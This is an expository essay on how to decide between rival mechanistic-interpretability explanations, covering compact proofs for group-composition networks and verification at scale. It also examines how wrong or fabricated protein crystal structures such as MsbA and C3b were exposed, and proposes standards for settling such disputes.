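The neuron outputs the sum of the two contributions, or zero if the sum is negative. If y moves the object from place 5 to place k, and x moves it from there to place 1, the contributions cancel. A positive output therefore means that xy does not move the object from place 5 to place 1, and the network favours answers that don't either. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative sums. Checking all 25 pairs of starting and finishing places identifies the permutation.

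Stander and colleagues then removed every neuron that did not follow the cosets of any subgroup. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks.

Two permutations share a coset of this kind whenever they move the same object to the same place, so counting shared cosets ranks the answers in the same order as the matrix formula. We therefore can't use the logits to choose between the two accounts, which differ on how the neurons produce those logits.

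### The missing structure

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. Their account starts from the five corners. The matrices of the standard representation only ever move these corners onto one another, and each neuron corresponds to a pair of them, i and j. If y(j) is the place to which y moves the object in place j, and x⁻¹(i) is the place from which x moves an object to place i, the neuron computes

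max( 0, v[x⁻¹(i)] − v[y(j)] )

where v is a list of five numbers. In the coset example, i is 1, j is 5 and v is 4, 2, 0, −2, −4. The new claims are that all the neurons for a representation use the same list, that every one of the 25 pairs has a neuron, and that neuron (i, j) counts against exactly those answers that move the object in place j to place i. Adding up the neurons gives

logit(z) = constant − Σⱼ max( 0, v[x⁻¹(z(j))] − v[y(j)] )

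If z is the right answer, x⁻¹(z(j)) equals y(j), so every term in the sum is zero. For any other answer, the same five numbers appear in a different order. If the numbers are all different, at least one term is then positive, which lowers the logit. With the list above, the right answer's logit is at least 2 higher than any other, whatever x and y are.

A network could fit the coset account and still give wrong answers. The account requires the contributions to cancel when xy is in the coset, but it doesn't rule out sums close to zero in other cases, and it leaves the output weights mostly unspecified.

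He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explained some of this structure theoretically in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They proved that in networks whose neurons square their inputs, training almost always leads each neuron to a single irreducible representation, with input and output weights that match in the way Wu and colleagues had observed.

### Why some representations are more common

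The third account also helps explain a puzzling result from the first study. In 50 training runs, the standard representation appeared much more often than the sign-standard one, which multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer representations with smaller matrices, but that wouldn't explain the difference because both use 4 × 4 matrices.

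A sign-standard matrix can move a corner to the point opposite another corner, so the set needs ten points instead of five. With one neuron per pair, the standard representation needs 5² = 25 of the 128 neurons, and the sign-standard one needs 10² = 100.

| Representation | Smallest set of points | Neurons for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (4 × 4) | 5 | 25 |
| First 5 × 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Sign-standard (4 × 4) | 10 | 100 |
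| Second 5 × 5 | 12 | 144 |
| 6 × 6 | 20 | 400 |

The 6 × 6 representation never appeared in the 50 runs. Wu and colleagues report that the order in this table matches how often the representations appear, but the match is weaker in the middle. Chughtai and colleagues describe the sign-standard and both 5 × 5 representations as about equally common, although they need very different numbers of neurons. A complete set for the second 5 × 5 representation wouldn't fit in the network, so networks must sometimes use incomplete sets.

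The number of neurons may also matter less in wide networks. He, Wang and colleagues found that wide networks trained on permutations of four objects learned representations with larger matrices more often. They attribute this to the random starting weights, which usually contain more of the larger representations.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that Wu and colleagues used to compare the accounts. A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without running it on every input. Its quality depends on its length, which is the amount of computation it takes, and its tightness, which is how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true one. Trying every input gives a perfectly tight result but takes the most computation. A guarantee of "at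 least 0%" takes none but is useless, or vacuous. A good explanation should make a short, tight proof possible. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on explanatory virtues, therefore treats compact proofs as a joint test of accuracy and simplicity.

Gross and colleagues first tried this on networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. According to their explanation, an attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it. They averaged the results over 151 networks:

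| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

A proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most damaging values possible. This avoids the usual choice between zero, an average and a value from another input, but it makes the test much harder to pass.

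Wu and colleagues applied the method to permutations in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network whose weights follow the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate its margin M, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one. Under the third account, this lead is the same for every input, so one input is enough.
3. For each input, use the differences between the two networks' weights to calculate D, the most that the real network could lose from this lead.
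4. Count the inputs for which M is greater than D. The real network must be right on all of these.

For example, suppose the idealised network's margin is 2. If every logit in the real network is within 0.7 of its idealised value, the right answer can lose at most 0.7 and a wrong answer can gain at most 0.7, so the margin is still at least 0.6. If the logits can differ by 1.2, the margin could disappear, so the input doesn't count, even if the real network gets it right.

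A false explanation still gives a valid guarantee, but a weaker one, because its idealised network is further from the real one, which increases D. Researchers can therefore try several versions of an explanation and keep the one with the best guarantee, as Wu and colleagues did for each network. Choosing the best of several scores on held-out data would make the result too optimistic, but choosing the best guarantee doesn't, because all of them are valid.

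### The results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for all of them. The third account gave an average guarantee of 50.4%, with most results close to either 0% or 100%. It fitted 55 of the networks, and its guarantees for those averaged 91.7%. Its guarantees for the other 45 must have averaged close to 0%, since 55% of 91.7% is already 50.4%.

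The proofs took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. These times don't include finding the explanation. The proofs should save more time for larger groups, because the time to try every input grows with the cube of the group's size, while the time for the proof grows with the square.

In many of the networks with poor guarantees, Wu and colleagues found that either the list v varied from neuron to neuron or some pairs had no neuron, contrary to their account. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams reported, so those properties alone could not have revealed these departures. Because Wu and colleagues found the departures by studying the failed proofs, the 50.4% is a fairer measure of how widely their account holds than the 91.7%.

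They say they could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier account alone, but they describe a full proof attempt only for the coset account. The matrix account would be hard to test this way because it doesn't specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

### The same interventions on a network without cosets

Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with a series of interventions, and the network responded to each one as they predicted. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the whole group and the one containing only zero, so the coset account can't apply. The table gives the accuracy after each intervention.

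| Change to the network | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contributions | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Make negative sums positive instead of zero | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

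The results went in the same direction on both tasks. This comparison has one weakness, which is that McCracken and colleagues found "approximate cosets" in modular addition networks, so something similar to the coset account might still apply there. But at least one of the interventions has a simpler explanation. Stander and colleagues found that making negative sums positive reduced the network's error, and they considered this evidence against matrix multiplication. A neuron's usual output for a sum s is

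max(0, s) = (s + |s|) / 2

In the third account, the s/2 parts cancel when the network adds up all the pairs, so using |s| instead just doubles the useful signal. This makes an already correct network more confident.

Interventions give stronger evidence when a prediction fails, whereas proofs give stronger evidence when they succeed. If the network had responded differently from the coset account's prediction, that would have been strong evidence against the account. The correct prediction supports it only weakly, because networks with other algorithms respond in the same way. A tight guarantee from a short proof strongly supports an explanation, because the idealised network has to be close to the real one. A poor guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, since the explanation may be wrong, incomplete, or correct but hard to use in a proof.

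### Judgement in writing the proof

The coset account's score of 0% therefore doesn't refute it. Wu and colleagues had to decide how to treat everything the account leaves unspecified, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strong. Someone who favoured the coset account might find a better proof. Wu and colleagues also showed that the account would guarantee perfect accuracy if the weights met some extra conditions, which the trained networks didn't match closely.

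The choice of proof can matter a lot, even when the explanation of the network stays the same. In their work on the largest of four numbers, Gross and colleagues used, among other techniques, a more careful way of finding the smallest possible value of a sum. Without it, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%, with about the same amount of computation. A comparison between two explanations is therefore fairer if supporters of each have tried to write the best proof for it.

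Wu and colleagues got no useful guarantee when they adapted their method to the networks' loss, which takes confidence into account. Their account was also less successful on other groups, failing to fit 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

### Attempts at larger networks

All of these networks have a single layer of attention or of neurons. In deeper networks, small errors can build up from one layer to the next. They may mostly cancel in practice, but a proven bound has to cover the worst case, in which they all add up, unless the explanation includes a reason why they don't. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in one attention head. When they simplified three of its matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

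*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to avoid writing a new proof by hand for every network. It uses a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes the activations of many layers with a single set of features. The error limit ε for each layer l depends on the one before:

εˡ ≤ Kˡ · εˡ⁻¹ + new error in layer l

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 3 in every layer, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 590 after ten layers. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful limits within a single MLP layer but not for the whole network.

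Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. In a typical neuron, the largest feature supplied only 30% of the total input from features. Training the crosscoder to reduce this overlap raised the share to 80% but made its reconstruction of the activations about 20% worse. With less overlap, the proof's simplifications are more accurate, but not yet accurate enough for the whole network.

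Other researchers have made the problem easier by proving narrower claims. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used an automatic solver to check circuits in a network the size of GPT-2, but only after removing a normalisation step, replacing attention heads with short programs and adjusting some output weights. The guarantees apply to this altered network and a stated set of inputs. A circuit with three edges passed for a task about closing quotation marks, but for a similar task with brackets, the extracted circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 heads.

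*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) keeps the network unchanged but covers only inputs close to a chosen one. The paper tests how its method scales on five networks with 1,200 to 265,000 parameters. The method's limits on the output were 99.2% narrower than a simpler method's for the smallest network but only 79.5% narrower for the largest, and they were looser still for a layer of GPT-2.

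## Wrong protein structures and what exposed them

Structural biologists have no equivalent of these proofs, so when two atomic models of a protein disagree, they have to find evidence that fits only one. More X-ray measurements of the same kind can't always provide it, because some different structures produce exactly the same diffraction spots. Several wrong structures have also passed the usual checks and stayed in the literature for years.

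### Structures that produce the same spots

The brightness of a spot depends only on how the atoms are spaced relative to one another. For identical atoms in one dimension, the squared amplitude of reflection h is

|F(h)|² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(2πh(xᵢ − xⱼ))

where xᵢ is the position of atom i and the sums run over all pairs of atoms. Taking the mirror image turns every x into −x, so each difference changes sign. The cosine of an angle and its negative are equal, so the amplitude stays the same.

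Two structures can also have all the same distances between atoms without being mirror images. *Homometry in the light of coherent beams* (2013) gives the example of six atoms at positions 0, 1, 4, 10, 12 and 17, and another six at 0, 1, 8, 11, 13 and 17. In both cases, the 15 distances between atoms are 1 to 13, 16 and 17, each occurring once. Linus Pauling and M. D. Shappell found such a pair in 1930 while studying the mineral bixbyite, and Patterson (1939) named the phenomenon in *Homometric Structures*. *Homometric subsets of ℤₙ with cardinality 5* (2024) classifies such structures for five identical atoms in a repeating pattern and finds triples as well as pairs.

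Held-out reflections can't break these ties, because both atomic models predict the same amplitude for every reflection. Measuring the faint scattering between the diffraction spots, which a coherent X-ray beam can in theory reveal, can sometimes help. Suppose a pattern repeats every eight places, with atoms at 0, 1, 3 and 4 in one crystal and at 0, 1, 2 and 5 in another. If we measure the distance between each pair of atoms the shorter way round the repeat, we get 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4 in both crystals, so their spots are identical. But within a single unit, only the second pattern has two atoms five places apart, which changes the scattering between the spots. This measurement would not help with the six-atom structures, because their distances match even without the repetition.

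Such ties seem to be rare. *Can single crystal X-ray diffraction determine a structure uniquely?* (2020) reports a search of known crystal structures for "sisters" with the same single-crystal intensities. The search found 946 structures with a sister, but only 31 when it took account of each atom's element. A protein's sister would also have to form a continuous chain with normal bond lengths, which should rule out most candidates. The mirror image is harder to exclude this way because all its bond lengths are normal.

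### How anomalous scattering breaks the mirror tie

Crystallographers can often recognise a mirrored protein from its chemistry. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and their helices normally twist to the right. In a sharp map, a mirrored protein would have right-handed amino acids and left-handed helices, but a blurred map may not show either.

Anomalous scattering provides separate evidence. At certain X-ray energies, atoms such as selenium or mercury absorb some of the radiation, and part of the wave they scatter is out of step with the rest. The two reflections in a Friedel pair, h and −h, then differ slightly in amplitude.

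For example, suppose a crystal's repeating unit has an ordinary atom at its start and a heavy atom a quarter of the way along. The ordinary atom scatters a wave of strength 1. The heavy atom scatters a main wave of strength 2 and an anomalous wave of strength 1, a quarter of a cycle out of step with the main one. For h = 1, the heavy atom's position puts its main wave a quarter of a cycle out of step with the ordinary atom's wave, and its anomalous wave half a cycle out of step. The anomalous wave therefore cancels the ordinary atom's, leaving an amplitude of 2. For h = −1, the position shifts the heavy atom's waves the other way, which brings the anomalous wave into step with the ordinary atom's. These two waves add up to a strength of 2, and the main wave is a quarter of a cycle out of step with them, so the total amplitude is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83.

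| | Amplitude for h = 1 | Amplitude for h = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| No anomalous scattering, either structure | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Anomalous scattering, original structure | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Anomalous scattering, mirror image | 2.83 | 2.00 |

Real differences are much smaller, but the principle is the same. A crystallographer who knows which member of each pair is brighter can tell a structure from its mirror image. But if somebody accidentally swaps the two columns, the data will fit the mirror image instead.

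### MsbA and EmrE

Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute published five papers between 2001 and 2005 on the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two proteins that carry substances across bacterial membranes. An in-house program that converted intensities into amplitudes had swapped the members of each Friedel pair. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, investigated why nobody in the laboratory noticed the swap.

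Crystallographers use heavy atoms to work out the phases. The data fit the arrangement of these atoms and its mirror image equally well, so crystallographers try both. If the data are correct, only the correct arrangement gives a readable map. If the data are swapped, the readable map comes from the mirrored arrangement and shows the protein in mirror image.

Jeffrey reproduced the mistake by swapping the pairs in data from two unrelated proteins. The table shows the correlation that one program reported as a measure of phase quality.

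| Protein and resolution | Data | Readable map | Unreadable map |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC159, 1.8 Å | Correct | 73.5% | 53.0% |
| MC159, 1.8 Å | Swapped | 73.6% | 57.8% |
| S2P, 3.8 Å | Correct | 64.8% | 60.4% |
| S2P, 3.8 Å | Swapped | 64.3% | 59.0% |

The score distinguishes readable maps from unreadable ones but doesn't show that the swapped data produced a mirror image. Someone looking at the maps could have seen the difference, since the direction of the helices was visible even at 3.8 Å. Jeffrey found it very difficult to see at 4.5 Å, the resolution of the first MsbA structure.

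Chang's team built a normal, right-handed atomic model into the mirrored map, and essentially every atom ended up in the wrong place. The helices roughly fit the map, but the chain could not follow the density in detail. The map also had gaps in the loops between helices, and the team connected the helices in the wrong order.

The free R value did indicate a problem with the first MsbA structure. R-work was 38% and R-free was 45%, above the 40% at which Brünger had advised caution. R-free for structures of similar resolution in the Protein Data Bank ranged from 22% to 45%, with an average of 33%. The team attributed the poor fit to disorder in the crystal. To represent the disorder, they refined 16 copies of the atomic model at once, each of which could take a slightly different position. R-work fell to 27% and R-free to 38%.

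The new model had 16 times as many parameters but no more measurements, and the wider gap between the two values (11 points instead of 7) was a sign of overfitting. But R-free had fallen too, which seemed to support the change. The copies probably described the data better than a single one, because spreading out badly placed atoms reduces how much they worsen the fit. R-free was also too low because the randomly chosen test set was not independent of the working set.

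For three of the five structures, the team had discarded the weakest reflections as well. Jeffrey illustrates the effect with the corrected MsbA structures, where leaving out up to 32% of the reflections lowered the R values by up to four percentage points. After all these choices, R-free was a poor guide to which structures were right:

| Protein | Wrong structure: R-work | Wrong structure: R-free | Corrected structure: R-work | Corrected structure: R-free |
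|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsbA from *E. coli* | 27% | 38% | 28% | 31% |
| MsbA from *S. typhimurium* | 28% | 33% | 34% | 36% |
| EmrE with a bound compound | 28% | 35% | 33% | 36% |
| EmrE alone | 32% | 35% | 34% | 36% |

In three of the four cases, the wrong structure has the lower R-free. The comparison isn't fair, because the corrected structures used a single copy and kept the weak reflections, and some had a different resolution. It still shows that refinement choices can shift R-free by more than the difference between a right and a wrong structure. The gap between R-work and R-free was larger for the wrong structure in all four cases, though by only one point for EmrE alone.

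Some researchers doubted the first structure from the start because it conflicted with biochemical experiments on related proteins. Christopher Higgins, who worked on the same protein family, told Gawrylewski in *Retractions unsettle structural bio* that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". The later papers seemed to confirm the first, and each had its own experimental phases. But their data had the same sign error, and the researchers interpreted the new maps with the earlier structures in mind.

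In September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published the structure of Sav1866, a related transporter, at 3.0 Å resolution. It was incompatible with the published structure of MsbA. Chang's team then traced the error to the program and retracted three papers in December 2006 and the other two in 2007. Other researchers had cited the five papers 729 times by the time of the first retractions. Christopher Tate also presented new evidence about EmrE in a 2006 review.

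Comparing the structures with known proteins might have revealed a problem earlier, but not reliably. Part of MsbA resembles a protein called HisP, whose structure was already known. Jeffrey found that the wrong *E. coli* structure matched HisP over only 44 amino acids, compared with 90 for the correct one. For *S. typhimurium*, however, the wrong structure matched over 195 and the correct one over 176. The researchers knew about the resemblance when they built their MsbA structures, which may have influenced the result.

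Illergård, Callegari and Elofsson (2010), in *MPRAP*, had more success with a program that predicts from a protein's sequence which amino acids are buried inside it. They scored how well each structure matched these predictions, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The five retracted structures scored between −0.19 and 0.26, and two correct structures from the MsbA family scored 0.64 and 0.69. This check is promising because it doesn't use the diffraction data. But seven structures, whose status was already known, are too few to show how often it would flag a correct structure as wrong.

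### C3b

In 2006, *Nature* published three structures of C3b, an immune system protein, each from a different laboratory. Two broadly agreed. *Community recommendations on cryoEM data archiving and validation* (Kleywegt, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, from a group at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, as an outlier with physically unlikely features. This structure placed one part of the protein far from the main body and showed another part unfolded.

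An outlier is not necessarily wrong, since proteins can change shape. Critics therefore downloaded the diffraction data that the Alabama group had deposited. They could reproduce the published R values, and the atomic model and the data were consistent with each other. But the combination was physically implausible in several ways:

- The molecules formed layers separated by a gap of 30 to 40 Å, with nothing to hold the crystal together.
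- The data lacked any sign of the disordered water that fills the spaces in a protein crystal. This water scatters X-rays too, which weakens the reflections for coarse features.
- Exposed stretches of the chain appeared as rigid as buried ones, although exposed atoms normally move more.

The gap between R-work and R-free was also unusually small. The Alabama group replied in August 2007 that fragments of a contaminating protein filled the space between the layers, and maintained that the structure was correct.

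The university and then the US Office of Research Integrity investigated other structures besides C3b. The Office found that H. M. Krishna Murthy, a crystallographer in the Alabama group, had falsified or fabricated 11 protein structures, including C3b, and the diffraction data for six of them. Murthy admitted errors but denied misconduct. A judge at the US health department upheld the finding in the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Amended Recommended Decision* (2018). Eight of the 11 structures had atoms in physically impossible positions, often with more than one atom in the same place. For several of them, the deposited diffraction data matched even these impossible atoms.

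R-free cannot detect "measurements" that somebody calculated from an atomic model, because the reflections in the test set will fit the model as well as the rest do. Knowing that real crystals contain water was more useful, because whoever produced the data had left it out. The Protein Data Bank's checks had also flagged problems such as overlapping atoms in some of Murthy's entries, but Murthy deposited the structures without correcting them.

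The critics challenged C3b within a year, but *Nature* did not retract the paper until April 2016, and the official finding took effect in April 2018. Seven of Murthy's 12 entries were still in the archive when the Office asked for their removal that month, according to RCSB PDB's *Conclusion of ORI Misconduct Review Results in Obsoletion of PDB Structures*. Some of the other fabricated structures had gone unchallenged for much longer. One, of a dengue virus enzyme, appeared in 1999, and its journal retracted it in 2009, after the C3b dispute had drawn attention to Murthy's work.

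### CEACAM1 and TIM-3

Richard Blumberg's group at Harvard Medical School studied how two proteins on immune cells, CEACAM1 and TIM-3, bind to each other. They published a crystal structure of the pair at 3.4 Å resolution, which the Protein Data Bank released in November 2014 (RCSB PDB, *Crystal structure of the chimeric protein human CEACAM1*, 2014).

Eric Sundberg, a structural biologist at the University of Maryland, learned of the paper through a journal club. Retraction Watch's *Structural biology corrections highlight best of the scientific process* (2016) reports that Sundberg became suspicious because the statistics were worse than expected and CEACAM1 was known to bind strongly to other copies of itself. The crystal might therefore contain only CEACAM1.

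To test this rival explanation, Sundberg's team downloaded the data and fitted an atomic model with two copies of CEACAM1. This model fitted the data better. Blumberg's group checked the result and agreed that it was better by most statistical measures. They replaced the archive entry in October 2015 and published a correction in *Nature* in March 2016. The replacement has an R-work of 0.23 and an R-free of 0.28, according to the Protein Data Bank's *Crystal structure of the protein human CEACAM1* (2015).

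Helliwell, McMahon and colleagues (2017) explain in *The science is in the data* how the mistake probably happened. The two proteins fold into similar shapes, so at low resolution one could be mistaken for the other. The TIM-3 in the sample had apparently broken down during crystallisation, so only CEACAM1 crystallised.

In this case, the ordinary statistics could distinguish the two explanations, but only after somebody had proposed the right one. The poor values for the original structure showed that something was wrong, but not what it was. A crystallographer who compared only different arrangements of CEACAM1 with TIM-3 would still have had the wrong protein after choosing the best arrangement.

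The correction did not settle whether the two proteins bind in the body, because the diffraction data could only show what was in the crystal. Blumberg's group added evidence from other methods that they bind, and *High resolution X-ray and NMR structural study of human T-cell immunoglobulin* later described a binding test based on the interaction. But De Sousa Linhares, Kellner and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *TIM‐3 and CEACAM1 do not interact in cis and in trans*.

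Critics have corrected other structures in a similar way. In February 2014, Qiu-Xing Jiang's group published a cryo-EM structure of the filaments formed by the immune protein MAVS. Edward Egelman, who had worked on a sharper structure of the same filaments, thought the group had assumed the wrong symmetry. Jiang's group had placed three subunits at each level, with levels 16.8 Å apart, while the sharper structure was a single spiral rising 5.1 Å per subunit. The group first argued that both could be right, because the protein might take a different form in living cells. Egelman then obtained their images and showed that the single spiral fitted them better. The group later collected sharper data and also got the single spiral.

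Helliwell and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a published structure of SMN, a human protein needed by motor neurons, turned out to be that of a bacterial protein that had contaminated the sample. The critics noticed that water-repelling parts of the chain, which normally point inwards, pointed outwards. They then fitted the bacterial protein to the data and got a better R-free.

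### What exposed the errors

| Structure | Published | Public challenge or replacement | Retraction or correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsbA | September 2001 | September 2006 | December 2006 |
| C3b | 2006 | August 2007 | April 2016 |
| CEACAM1 with TIM-3 | November 2014 | October 2015 | March 2016 |
| MAVS | February 2014 | December 2014 | August 2015 |

Structures from other laboratories exposed the errors in MsbA, C3b and MAVS because those laboratories had not relied on the same processing. Chang's five papers agreed with one another, but all relied on the same program and expectations, so their agreement was weak evidence.

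Knowledge from outside the experiment helped in every case. Critics knew how related transporters behaved, that protein crystals contain water, and that CEACAM1 pairs with itself. Researchers who study neural networks have much less knowledge of this kind. Nobody has a list of features that every learned algorithm must have, so a mistaken circuit is less likely to look impossible.

Access to the data let critics of C3b, CEACAM1 and MAVS test their suspicions without repeating the experiments. When researchers suspected an error in a 2004 structure of resveratrol, a small molecule found in grapes, the original images weren't available. According to Helliwell and colleagues, the researchers had to buy the material, grow new crystals and measure them again, and they published the corrected structure in 2016. Access to data doesn't fully explain why some errors took longer to resolve than others.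 For five years, researchers who doubted MsbA had no comparable complete structure to check it against, and most of the delay over C3b came after the critics published their objections.

Summary statistics also helped expose the errors, but to a lesser extent. A high R-free was an early sign that the MsbA structure was wrong, and poor statistics helped make Sundberg suspicious. Researchers also used statistics to compare rival atomic models of CEACAM1. The errors persisted when researchers explained away a bad value or adjusted the refinement until the value looked acceptable.

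These cases can't show how often R-free works, because retractions and corrections are a selected sample. If a poor R-free leads a crystallographer to fix a mistake before publication, there is nothing to retract or correct. The published cases are therefore mostly ones in which the routine checks failed or somebody ignored them. They also come from proteins important enough for other laboratories to study, which makes independent structures look more reliable as a safeguard than they are for obscure proteins. The fabricated structure of a dengue enzyme lasted ten years, and similar errors may remain in structures that nobody has had a reason to check.

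## A standard for settling disputes between explanations

Critics could test the C3b structure because the Alabama group had deposited its diffraction measurements, which the Protein Data Bank did not yet require. The archive made this compulsory for all crystallographers in 2008, and Kleywegt and colleagues describe the change as a direct result of the C3b case. In 2010 the archive also began requiring the measurements behind structures determined by another method, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). From then on, it could compare every new atomic model from these two methods with the measurements behind it.

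### How structural biology made checking routine

A panel of experts met in 2008 to choose the checks. Since 2013 the archive has produced a standard validation report for each new X-ray structure, and it later added reports for older entries. Kleywegt, Velankar and Patwardhan (2018), in *Structural biology data archiving*, explain why some of these checks are worth more than others. Normal bond lengths show only that the refinement program worked as intended, because it was set to keep them normal. An atomic model has much better evidence behind it if it also predicts data that nobody used in building it, such as the held-out reflections. An unusual feature is probably real if the density map clearly supports it.

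Each report starts with a one-page summary for editors and referees who may not be structural biologists. It gives percentiles that compare the structure with the whole archive and with structures of similar resolution. A reader who doesn't know whether an R-free of 0.28 is good can see whether most comparable structures do better or worse. The percentiles change as the archive grows. In April 2026 the archive reissued every report with percentiles based on its contents at the end of 2025 (Flatt, 2026, *Updated Validation Reports for Released PDB and EMDB Entries*).

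Cryo-EM followed more slowly. Depositing half-maps became mandatory for most new maps on 25 February 2022, as Flatt (2022) announced in *Deposition of Half-maps for Certain EM Entries Now Mandatory*. A 2020 workshop had recommended this, and Kleywegt and colleagues published the workshop's conclusions in 2024. The workshop also asked researchers to deposit every map shown in a figure and every mask they applied, with a note of each mask's purpose. It asked for the particle images too, so that others could recompute a map and catch errors like those alleged in the HIV trimer dispute.

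Since October 2025, validation reports for new cryo-EM structures have included a percentile for how well the atomic model fits the map, based on a measure called the Q-score (Persikova, 2025, *Introducing the first 3DEM Model-Map percentile slider to the wwPDB validation report*). *Q-score as a reliability measure* also describes a percentile among maps of similar resolution, for which a value near 50% is normal. Values below 5% or above 95% are warnings, and a value above 95% may point to an overfitted atomic model or an oversharpened map.

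The field also runs modelling challenges, in which many groups interpret the same data. In *Outcomes of the EMDataResource Cryo-EM Ligand Modeling Challenge*, 17 groups submitted 61 atomic models of small molecules bound to larger ones, all based on three published maps. The quality varied, and the organisers concluded that no single score was enough to judge it. A similar exercise for circuits would measure how often real teams disagree about the same network, which Mahale's grid of analyses does not measure.

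### What researchers have proposed for interpretability

Interpretability has no compulsory archive and no agreed set of checks. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still called the lack of standard evaluation a persistent problem. Methods that explain the same behaviour may divide the network into attention heads, neurons or learned features, and their scores aren't comparable. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions that would make its causal conclusion the only possible one. The papers often gave a score such as faithfulness instead. A second check of 30 papers, coded by two people, gave a similar result, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one,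 and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a fuller reporting routine. Researchers would state which behaviour, questions and candidate explanations they considered and how they measured error. They would report the best candidate's error, which shows whether any candidate is good enough. If several fit equally well, they would report all of them. They would also give the uncertainty, compare the result with null networks and list the alternatives that remain open. Researchers could still choose questions that favour one explanation, but readers would be able to see the choice. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

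Mahale proposes a threshold for deciding when a company may file an explanation with a regulator. The company lists every analysis that a competent analyst could defend, citing a source for each setting, and runs them all. If π\* is the share of analyses that give the commonest statement, the company may file that statement at tolerance α only when

π\* ≥ 1 − α

The loosest tolerance Mahale considered was α = 0.20, which requires the most common statement to cover 80% of the analyses. For indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, it covered 41%. The threshold is practical because the regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is right.

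The standard is also more lenient than it sounds. If 80% of analyses give one statement, two analysts who choose their settings at random will agree with a probability between 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so they would still file different statements about a third of the time. Tightening α to 0.05 reduces this to about a tenth of the time. A statement can also pass because all the analyses share a bias. Since the company draws up the list of settings, it could leave out those that give awkward answers.

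Other proposals concern what makes an explanation good. *Evaluating Explanations* takes its criteria from the philosophy of science and gives three of them the most weight in choosing between rivals. The explanation should be simple, it should succeed on data that nobody had when they proposed it, and it should be hard to vary. By the paper's definition, an explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it increases

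log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k measures complexity. Suppose somebody adds an exception for sentences about necklaces to the IOI algorithm. If the exception takes 20 bits to state but improves the fit by only 12, the original is better. This penalises explanations that survive by collecting exceptions. It is less useful for choosing between Clock and Pizza, because two quite different explanations can each be better than all their close variants. The paper also lists three measures of simplicity, which can rank explanations differently.

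*The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, part of a framework for judging mechanistic claims, is mostly about wording. Ablation can show that head 9.9 belongs to a circuit for IOI, but calling it a "Name Mover" is a claim about what the head does. That claim requires further evidence, for example that the head's weights would make it copy names. Researchers who used only one search method should write "a circuit" and not "the circuit". The framework grades claims from "proposed" to "validated", and a claim can't reach the second-highest grade, "triangulated", until researchers have addressed possible alternatives using at least two methods with different assumptions. Each grade describes the support for a single claim, so two rival explanations could in principle earn the same grade.

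In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) focus more on what happens after publication. They propose a public platform for replications, failed experiments and criticisms that are too small for a paper. It would record which assumptions each claim depends on and alert readers if one proved false. The platform has no users yet. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

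### A proposed procedure

None of these proposals includes a procedure for settling a dispute between two teams with conflicting explanations. The procedure suggested below combines the proposals' ideas with the safeguards from structural biology. No journal or laboratory has adopted it.

1. Both teams write down their claims, including the network, the behaviour, the range of inputs and the level of detail. Each team says whether its pathway is merely enough to produce the behaviour or is the only one that does.
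2. They test whether the claims are equivalent, for instance by running each circuit on the inputs used to find the other. They run the same test on two mechanisms known to differ, to check that it can detect a difference.
3. They register a prediction on which the explanations disagree. They also agree how large a lead would matter and how accurate an explanation must be to survive at all.
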